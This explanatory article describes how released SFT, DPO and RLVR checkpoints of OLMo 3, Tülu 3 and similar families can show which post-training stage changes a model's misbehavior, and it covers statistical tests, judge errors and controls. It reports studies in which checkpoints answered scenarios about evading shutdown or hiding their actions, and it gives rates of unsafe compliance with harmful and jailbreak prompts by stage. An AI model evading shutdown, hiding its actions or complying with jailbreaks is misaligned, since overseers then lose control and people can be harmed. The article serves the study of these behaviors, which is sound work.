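# Which post-training stage causes misbehavior? Evidence from released SFT, preference-tuned and RLVR checkpoints

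## What are the stages of post-training, and which models are released after each?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages, each with its own data and objective. The last stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, are called post-training. If the finished model misbehaves, for instance by helping with a harmful request or agreeing with a user who is wrong, any of these stages could be responsible. Testing only the finished model cannot show which one, because it carries the effects of all of them. A few developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from the end of each stage. Anyone can run the same test on these checkpoints to see where the result changes.

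Benchmark scores show why intermediate checkpoints matter. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three successive checkpoints of a 405-billion-parameter model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 63.4 after the first stage of post-training, 59.9 after the second and 67.3 after the third. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a gain of about four points but miss that the second stage made the model worse at mathematics, and it could miss a temporary rise or fall in bad behavior in the same way.

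### The base model and supervised fine-tuning

The most thoroughly documented training sequence is that of OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter phase on long documents follows. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions as an assistant would.

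Ai2's base models have already been trained on some assistant-like text, because Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare for later stages. A trait that seems to originate in post-training may therefore come from midtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses to prompts. It raises the probability of every token in each response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training treats errors and bad habits in the examples the same way as correct steps, so it makes the model more likely to reproduce them too.

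OLMo 3 Think is the OLMo 3 variant that reasons before it answers. The SFT set for its 7B (seven-billion-parameter) version has about 2.27 million examples. Roughly 72 percent are mathematics, science and code. About 4 percent come from safety collections, whose prompts include harmful requests and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing).

Other language models wrote the responses in OLMo 3's reasoning SFT data. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team, generated most of the reasoning on mathematics, code and precise instructions, while DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses to the chat and safety prompts. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, is called distillation. OLMo 3's reasoning SFT is thus distillation, the same basic method that produced DeepSeek's small distilled models on Qwen bases. A model can be both distilled and trained by reinforcement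 learning, as the final OLMo 3 Think is.

A student model can pick up more than skill from its teacher, so Ai2 filtered out responses that mentioned other developers, traces with excessive repetition, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Ettinger and colleagues say that preserving a model's own identity after heavy distillation takes meaningful work on the data. These filters catch only what someone thought to search for, so a teacher's subtler habits, such as how it phrases a refusal or how sure it sounds, would presumably get through.

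### Preference tuning with DPO

The next stage uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]
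$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from the start of the stage, normally the SFT checkpoint. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

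Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 both use a length-normalized version, which divides each of the two logarithms by the number of tokens in its response. This is meant to weaken the known bias of people and judge models toward longer answers, which makes a model tuned on their preferences wordy.

Both families use $\beta = 5$. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-ratio per token by 0.02 for the chosen response and lowers it by 0.08 for the rejected one, the gap is 0.1, which $\beta$ scales to 0.5, and the loss drops to about 0.47. If the log-ratio instead falls by 0.02 for the chosen response and by 0.12 for the rejected one, the gap is again 0.1 and the loss is the same. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely than before, because the loss depends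 only on the gap between the two log-ratios.

The DPO formula also has no term for truth or harmlessness, so what a model learns from it depends on how someone sorted the pairs. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and randomly picked the rejected one from the lower-scoring responses.

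OLMo 3 Think's developers built the preference pairs for this stage without having anyone, human or model, judge the responses. They used delta learning, in which every chosen response comes from a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) and every rejected one from a weak model (here Qwen3-0.6B, about fifty times smaller). The method assumes that the larger model's response is better often enough for the difference (the "delta") to provide a useful training signal, even when the chosen response isn't especially good.

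Ettinger and colleagues tested that assumption on a development version of the 7B model, which averaged 70.3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the Qwen3-32B responses lowered the average to 64.5, apparently because the model had already learned from better material. DPO on the same responses, each paired with one from Qwen3-0.6B, instead raised it to 72.9, so the gain came from the contrast between the paired responses and not from the chosen text. But a large and a tiny model differ in much besides reasoning skill, possibly including how readily each gives in to a user who is wrong, and DPO can't separate the intended difference from the others.

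For OLMo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, Ai2 supplemented the Qwen pairs with multi-turn conversations and preference pairs judged by GPT-4.1. For chat, it kept only pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens, again to discourage wordiness.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the last stage, the model writes its own responses instead of receiving ones written by others, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert and colleagues, a program checks the answer and gives the reward. In OLMo 3, the mathematics checker compares only the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, so a response with bad reasoning but the right answer still earns the full reward. For code, the program runs a set of tests, and for instruction following,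 it checks constraints such as a required format.

The model has to learn from these rewards which of its answers to favor. OLMo 3 builds on a method known as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is its reward compared with the average of the group. This score is the advantage. OLMo 3 uses the plain difference,

$$
A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j
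$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group, which is eight in OLMo 3. Say two of the eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for the other six.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages would become about +1.73 and −0.58. Ai2 left the division out because it gives undue weight to questions that are nearly always or almost never solved. Without the division, a lone success among eight tries has an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each success when half the tries are right, a ratio of 1.75. With the division, the ratio is 2.65.

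If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, so OLMo 3's training code drops such groups and draws new prompts. RLVR can therefore reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. Ai2 also removed the penalty that GRPO normally applies when the model drifts from its starting point, so this stage limits drift less than DPO does.

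Not all of the rewards in OLMo 3's RLVR stage are verifiable. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the Think variant's RLVR set are general chat, where no program can check the answer. Instead, a language model, Qwen3-32B, scores the response between 0 and 1, in some cases by comparing it with a reference answer. In the Instruct variant, the share of general chat is close to three tenths. If OLMo 3 became more flattering during RLVR, either Qwen3-32B's scoring or the checking programs could be responsible. Tülu 3's RLVR data cover only mathematics and precise instructions, so changes during that stage are easier to interpret. Neither family has a dedicated set of safety prompts in RLVR, though OLMo 3 has one in both SFT and DPO.

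### Which checkpoints are public

Tülu 3, released in November 2024, set the pattern for later releases. Ai2 and its collaborators applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and published the weights after each stage and the training data for all three. Meta never released Llama's pretraining data, so the public training data covers only post-training.

For OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, Ai2 also trained the base models and published their training data. Ai2 released the 32B OLMo 2 model in March 2025 (Ai2, 2025) and announced OLMo 3 on November 20 of that year. The names and sizes are as follows.

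| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, final; the 1B has one more RLVR checkpoint |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR; the 32B also has a longer RLVR run (3.1) |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR (the 32B carries the number 3.1) |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | RLVR only, in separate models for math, code, instruction following, general chat and a mix |

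The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the release, presents them as controlled experiments for researchers. They serve as a control group for studying misbehavior because nothing they do was learned from a teacher's responses in SFT, though it may have been learned from the reasoning traces in midtraining.

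Ai2 published the post-training data for OLMo 3 under the name Dolci, with a separate set for each stage and variant, so a researcher who finds that a behavior becomes much more common after DPO can read the preference pairs used in that stage. Ai2 also released snapshots from within the reinforcement learning runs. The model card for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* explains how to load them by step number, but a technical fault left only the last few for that model. Ai2 has not released a Think model that went directly from SFT to RLVR. It trained one for an internal comparison, in which the model averaged 71.9 on a benchmark subset, against 74.1 for the full sequence. Without that model, outsiders cannot separate what RLVR does by itself from what it does to a model that has already gone through DPO.

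Ai2 started the SFT stage of OLMo 3 Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, because this "warm start" improved the result. In a trial at 7B, it raised the benchmark average from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct model was therefore trained on 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning SFT data before the 3.4 billion tokens of its own SFT stage, although its answers are short and show no trace of the reasoning format. The difference between the base model and Instruct-SFT reflects both SFT runs, and the effect of the second is the change from Think-SFT to Instruct-SFT.

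Instruct-SFT descends from the base model but was not trained directly from it. This is easy to miss because Ai2's own overview table puts the base model directly above Instruct-SFT. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to dialects and other language varieties, draws an arrow from the base model to Instruct-SFT, and *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Think and Instruct as two lines that start from the same base model.

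Ai2 made OLMo 3.1 32B Think after the first release by continuing its best RLVR run for the 32B Think model. The run lasted another 21 days on 224 GPUs, from step 750 to step 2,300, with further passes over the same prompts. The score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they lacked computing power, not because performance had stopped improving. Researchers can compare the two models to see the effect of longer RLVR training on the same data with the same objective.

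The number 3.1 does not always mean a longer run of an earlier model. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct is the first Instruct model at its size. The 3.1 versions of RL-Zero use a different recipe, which allows longer answers, among other changes. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* comes from a laboratory at TU Darmstadt, a German university, rather than from Ai2. The laboratory gave OLMo 3 7B Think one more pass of RLVR.

Most developers publish far less. An open-weight release usually consists of a finished model that anyone can download, sometimes with its base model. Google released Gemma 3 in a pretrained and a post-trained version with nothing in between, and Alibaba did not release even the base model for Qwen3-32B. Because intermediate checkpoints are so rarely available, *BODHI* (2026), a study of how training affects the variety of a model's reasoning, trained most of its own from public base models. This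 gives full control over the training recipe, but the results apply to that recipe and not to Google's or Alibaba's.

Two releases from the second half of 2026 also include checkpoints from each post-training stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active per token, and public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers a Swiss model family at 8B and 70B and provides a separate download for each stage, along with the SFT data and preference pairs. Apertus is especially useful because the 8B model went through reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Ai2's order. If a behavior increases at DPO in both Apertus 8B and Ai2's models, the order of the stages is less likely to explain it.

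Several older or smaller families have public checkpoints for only some of the stages. *Not X, but When* (2026), which traces a stylistic tic in Mandarin output, used five families with public base and SFT checkpoints, of which only Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also had a DPO checkpoint. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between models, used seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT checkpoint and one later checkpoint. The later checkpoint comes from DPO in some lineages and from a form of reinforcement learning in others. In one of the seven, SmolLM2, the SFT checkpoint's listed parent is a version with a longer context window than the base model *Coopshift* tested, so part of the apparent effect of SFT in that family may come from the context extension.

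## How can checkpoints show which stage changed a behavior?

The stage effect is the change in a measured behavior between the checkpoint before a stage and the checkpoint after it. If $S(M)$ is the score of checkpoint $M$ on some test, and the developer started stage $k$ from checkpoint $M_{k-1}$ and ended it with $M_k$, then the stage effect is

$$
E_k = S(M_k) - S(M_{k-1})
$$

Adding up the stage effects gives the cumulative change since the base model $M_0$:

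$$
S(M_k) - S(M_0) = E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_k
$$

A stage's effect and the cumulative change from the base model can have opposite signs. If SFT cuts a model's rate of bad answers by 30 percentage points (pp) and DPO then raises it by 10 pp, DPO has made the model worse, but the model still gives fewer bad answers than the base model.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 questions to OLMo-3-7B-Think after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RLVR and at the end. Each question describes a scenario in which the model could serve its task by, for example, evading shutdown or hiding what it does. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.5 or more counted as bad. The rate of bad responses was 25.0 percent after SFT, 38.2 percent after DPO and 11.8 percent in the final model. The stage effect was therefore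 +13.2 pp for DPO and −26.3 pp for RLVR. The net drop from SFT to the final model was 13.2 pp, half the size of RLVR's effect.

### Testing a difference on shared questions

With 76 questions, a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 pp, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Both checkpoints answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question is a better test than checking whether their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, as those for SFT (15.8 to 35.5) and DPO (27.6 to 48.7) do. Some questions get bad answers from nearly every checkpoint and others from almost none, and the question-by-question comparison removes this shared variation.

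McNemar's exact test does so by counting only the answers that changed. If the two checkpoints were equally prone to bad answers, each changed answer would be as likely to have turned bad as to have turned good, like the toss of a fair coin. Let $c$ be the number that turned bad, $b$ the number that turned good and $n = b + c$. Unless $b$ and $c$ are equal, in which case $p = 1$, the two-sided p-value is

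$$
p = \frac{2}{2^n}\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{i}
$$

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The test is common in model comparisons. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 word by word.

From SFT to DPO, 18 answers turned bad, 8 turned good and the other 50 didn't change. The chance of a split at least this uneven in 26 coin tosses is about 0.08. From SFT to the final model, 3 answers turned bad and 13 turned good, and the corresponding probability is about 0.02. The net change is ten answers in both comparisons, but it is more likely to arise by chance in the first because 26 answers changed there, compared with 16 in the second.

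The p-value for DPO's effect is close enough to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 that the choice of formula matters. The exact test gives $p = 0.076$, while a common approximation, which divides the net change by the square root of $n$ and treats the result as normally distributed, gives $p = 0.0499$. The exact test is safer with counts this small.

Testing the effect of RLVR alone requires knowing how many answers changed between DPO and the final model, which Alparslan and colleagues did not publish. The totals still put an upper limit on $p$. There were 29 bad answers after DPO and 9 in the final model. In the least favorable case, all 29 turned good and nine different ones turned bad, and $p$ would still be below 0.002. The fall during RLVR is therefore much better supported than the rise at DPO.

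| Comparison | Turned bad | Turned good | Net change | Exact $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | 18 | 8 | +13.2 pp | 0.08 |
| SFT to RLVR step 200 | 22 | 6 | +21.1 pp | 0.004 |
| SFT to final model | 3 | 13 | −13.2 pp | 0.02 |
| DPO to final model | not published | not published | −26.3 pp | below 0.002 |

### Picking the worst of many checkpoints

Step 200 is the worst of the 15 later checkpoints that Alparslan and colleagues compared with SFT, so chance may be part of why its result looks much stronger than the one for DPO. If training had changed nothing and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The true figure is lower here because all 15 comparisons share the SFT checkpoint and neighboring checkpoints tend to behave alike.

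Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured this inflation of false positives in a simulation. Four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and comparing every pair of models took six tests. In 19 percent of 2,000 repetitions, at least one test gave a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4 percent.

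The Bonferroni correction multiplies the unrounded p-value for step 200 by 15, which gives about 0.056, just above the threshold. This correction is too strict when tests overlap as much as these do, so an early rise is still plausible, but the uncorrected value of 0.004 overstates the evidence for it. The comparison of SFT with the final model doesn't need the correction if the researchers planned that comparison before seeing the results.

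Such corrections also change conclusions on real benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes compared six public models of about 7B on 1,497 shared questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

None of this accounts for the randomness in a model's answers. Alparslan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This makes a test repeatable but shows only one of the answers a model might give. Chandrahas notes that when a model samples its answers instead, its score can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Ettinger and colleagues ran their benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The average standard deviation ranged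 from 0.16 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores before comparing models reduces this noise.

### What else changes along with the stage

A significant result shows that two checkpoints behave differently on a test, but it doesn't show why. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B's failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then hardly changed (49 after DPO, 48 after RLVR). The paper calls these comparisons observational because they do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

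A stage changes many things at once. The DPO stage of OLMo 3 Think introduced new prompts, responses from two Qwen3 models, a new loss and a new learning rate (the size of each training step). Ai2 also chose which checkpoints to release. For the 32B model's SFT, it tried four learning rates in parallel, then evaluated and merged the results, and it tried several learning rates again for DPO. The released checkpoints are therefore those that did well on Ai2's benchmarks, so a behavior that happens to correlate with high scores could appear in them even if the training objective didn't encourage it.

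The starting point also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints at 7B, across 15 tasks including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. It measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning, using the average distance between numerical representations of the texts. The table gives the results as percentages of the base model's diversity.

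| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of SFT | −62 | +24 (starting from Think-SFT) |
| Effect of DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Effect of RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues list a loss of 38 percent for Instruct's SFT stage, measured from the base model. But its starting point, Think-SFT, had already lost 62 percent, so Instruct's own SFT produced a gain of 24 points. Treating the two rounds of SFT as one stage makes the second look like a loss. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different measure, which is how much a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behavior. That score rose over post-training as a whole, but the second round of SFT lowered it from Think-SFT's level.

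DPO removed almost six times as much diversity in Instruct as in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SFT checkpoints DPO started from, since Think-SFT's answers were already so alike that DPO had little diversity left to remove, while Instruct-SFT's still varied. This is plausible, but the preference data also differed. For instance, Instruct's used responses written without reasoning. Training Instruct-SFT on Think's preference pairs could separate the two explanations, but nobody has published such a model. The study's broader conclusion, that the data and not the training method alone determine where diversity falls, needs similar caution because the SFT datasets differed in several ways. Think's responses came mostly from two teachers and Instruct's from a wider range of sources, but Instruct's data also lacked reasoning traces and included function calls (requests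 to outside software).

Benchmark scores also depend on the order of training stages. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved OLMo 3 more after DPO than directly after SFT. A stage's effect measured in one sequence may therefore not hold when stages are skipped or reordered.

It may not carry over to another model size either. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) examines OLMo 2 with a different measure of diversity, the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the 7B model's branching factor most, by 42.3 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for DPO. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. The paper concludes that each stage's contribution depends on the recipe and the model's size. This comparison covers only one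 task and one model at each size, so the reversal could also be peculiar to these two models.

### Answer format and judge errors

Comparisons that start with the base model have an extra problem because base models often don't answer in the expected form. If asked a harmful question, a base model may continue with more questions, and a judge model must then label text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did.

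A model can also have an ability without using it reliably. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the OLMo 3 base model solved 56 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K on a single attempt, and the final Think model solved 93 percent. Given 16 attempts, all the models solved at least 94 percent. When the base model is compared with the SFT checkpoint, a new readiness to give usable answers is therefore hard to separate from any change in what the model is inclined to do. Later stages are easier to interpret because the checkpoints before and after each stage both answer like assistants.

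Judge models can err more at one stage than at another. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label all the responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on 75 percent of them after SFT, 64 percent after DPO, 55 percent at step 200 and 88 percent for the final model. GPT-4o marked 46 percent of responses as bad at step 200. Two judges marking responses at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 55 percent is hardly better than chance. Agreement on the final model was high partly because GPT-4o marked few of its responses as bad. After DPO, the judges disagreed on 27 responses, while the measured effect of the stage was a net change of ten, which further weakens the evidence that bad responses increased at DPO.

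A judge's errors distort the comparison between checkpoints less when the error rate stays the same across stages. If a judge wrongly marks a third of good answers as bad at both checkpoints, a true difference of 12 points appears as 8 points in the same direction. If it wrongly marks a tenth of good answers as bad before the stage and a third after it, the stage can appear to have a large effect when it had none. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of responses from each checkpoint without telling them which checkpoint produced each response.

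### Controls that narrow the explanation

The simplest control is to keep the test fixed. Alparslan and colleagues used the same questions, system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), decoding method and limit of 1,024 tokens for every checkpoint. Fixed settings can still suit some checkpoints better than others. A limit of 1,024 tokens is tight for a model that reasons before it answers, and if training changes the length of its reasoning, it also changes how many responses the limit cuts off. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so this probably made the base model look less diverse than it would at 1.0.

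A second control tests whether the loss of diversity comes from the format of the responses or from the model's weights. Think models write a chain of thought and Instruct models don't, so the reasoning itself might have steered Think models toward similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and 32 percent on a coding test, but diversity did not recover after any stage, apart from small gains on stories and precise instructions. The researchers conclude that training had built the narrowing into the weights. Ai2 did not train the Think models to answer this way, so the intervention puts them in an unfamiliar situation, but the result still makes it unlikely that the written reasoning kept the answers alike.

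Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the lost diversity came from models making fewer errors. A model that gets more answers right will give more similar answers, which isn't harmful. When they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10 percent remained on one of the coding tests. Tests of misbehavior can have the same problem. A model that writes fewer false statements after a training stage may have become more honest, or it may just know more.

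The strongest control is to retrain a stage with one thing changed, for instance by repeating SFT without its safety data. Ai2 ran this kind of experiment when it compared SFT with DPO on the same Qwen3-32B responses.

*LLM Probability Concentration* makes a similar comparison using public models that developers outside Ai2 trained from one SFT checkpoint. SFT had lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and so did PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a learned reward. Because both started from the same model, different starting points cannot have masked a difference between the two methods, though their data and settings may differ.

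### How much one training run can show

Even a well-controlled comparison usually rests on a single base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how well one such model represents others trained the same way. They used one-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. The three runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers put each base model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

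Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 after adjustment for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same dataset and 0.779 for models from different datasets. The particular pretraining run therefore affected which jailbreaks worked far more than the pretraining data did. The pattern held when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in SFT and left DPO unchanged. It also held in a smaller check with human labels.

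The dataset accounted for about half of the variation in models' overall failure rates, the pretraining run for a third, and the order of the post-training examples for a fifth. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the datasets differed from each other. Comparing one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23 percent of the time. Using three base models per dataset reduced the typical error to 2.0 percentage points.

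Chang and colleagues did not measure stage effects, so these figures don't apply to them directly. The checkpoints in a released family share one base model, so its peculiarities partly cancel out when the checkpoints are compared. But a stage's effect may depend on those peculiarities, and a family shows that effect on only one base model. The effect of the order of the post-training examples does not cancel out. Its share of the variation suggests that order alone moved a model's failure rate by roughly 2 percentage points. An apparent stage effect of that size in a released family could therefore come from how the data was shuffled, however many questions the test contains. The study only covered models of up to one billion parameters, and larger models may vary less, or differently.

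McNemar's test cannot detect this kind of variation, because it takes the two checkpoints as given and tests only whether the result would hold on other questions. Checking whether the result would hold in another run of the same stage requires repeating that stage. Repeating a whole model's training takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each of ten 7B pretraining runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Repeating only the post-training takes much less. Ai2 spent about 47 days on pretraining the 32B OLMo 3 and nine on post-training the first Think model, including the search for good settings.

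## Which stage makes models refuse harmful requests, and which weakens it?

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7B OLMo 3 checkpoints on harmful requests: the base model, three stages each of Instruct and Think, and the five RL-Zero models. The requests came from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories, of which a loading error dropped four. Some of its prompts are mild, such as a request for words to irritate an unemployed spouse. AILuminate has 1,200 prompts covering hazards such as violent crime, defamation and unqualified professional advice.

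Each checkpoint generated one response per prompt with greedy decoding. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled an answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers with that label. The method scores the chain of thought separately, because a model can work out harmful instructions there and then refuse in its answer. For OLMo 3, Latif and colleagues published only the answer scores. They also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, a version of Mistral 7B that decides whether a response fulfills the request, and it marked far more responses as harmful than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

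| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe (%) | AILuminate, unsafe (%) | SORRY-Bench's own judge, fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think-SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think-DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct-DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
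| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

### Stage effects in the two branches

SFT accounted for most of the drop in the unsafe rate. The SFT round that produced Think-SFT lowered the rate by 30.1 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 21.6 points on AILuminate. Instruct's SFT round, which started from Think-SFT, lowered it by another 5.9 and 9.0 points, respectively. For comparison, three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, had unsafe rates of 3.4 to 5.5 percent on SORRY-Bench with the same judge.

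DPO then raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches and on both collections, by 2.3 to 4.4 pp. SORRY-Bench's own judge found a larger rise, of about 11 pp in each branch. Latif and colleagues did not publish how many answers changed between stages, but the rise on AILuminate is significant by McNemar's test even under the least favorable assumption about that number. Instruct went from about 58 unsafe answers to 107 ($p < 0.001$), and for Think $p$ is just under 0.01. On SORRY-Bench, the net change was only 14 answers for Think and ten for Instruct, which is too few to determine significance without the paired answers.

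RLVR lowered Think's rate by 4.6 pp on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 pp on AILuminate. It had no clear effect on Instruct, whose rate fell by 1.4 pp on one collection and rose by 0.9 pp on the other. Changes this small can appear without any training. When Latif and colleagues ran Instruct-SFT a second time with the same greedy settings, its score rose from 3.0 to 3.9 percent on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8 to 5.4 percent on AILuminate. Even with greedy decoding, tiny rounding differences can change one token and then everything after it. The final Instruct model also scored 3.9 percent on SORRY-Bench, so only AILuminate gives good evidence that Instruct ended up less safe than it was after SFT.

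### Why SFT lowers the unsafe rate

The base model's unsafe rate was 39 percent, but the other 61 percent of its responses may include off-topic continuations, which also count as safe, as well as refusals. SFT therefore probably added more refusals than the fall in the unsafe rate suggests.

The most likely cause is the safety data. Think's SFT set has about 90,000 examples from safety collections and Instruct's has about 110,000. Fine-tuning without suitable data can have the opposite effect. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which compares models before and after further training, SFT made responses substantially more harmful, while RLVR left harmfulness about the same.

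The effect of safety fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), fine-tuning on STAR-1, a safety dataset of only 1,000 examples, clearly improved a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 but did almost nothing for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. *Beyond SFT* attributes the difference to STAR-1's examples, which resemble the text that DeepSeek-derived models write. A model whose style already matches the safety data may therefore need very little of it.

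In experiments on Ai2's own recipe, Ettinger and colleagues added safety data to a small SFT mix and, separately, removed it from a DPO mix, but they published comparisons of these mixes only on capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Safety scores for the same models would show directly how much of each stage's effect on safety comes from the safety prompts.

### Ai2's own safety scores

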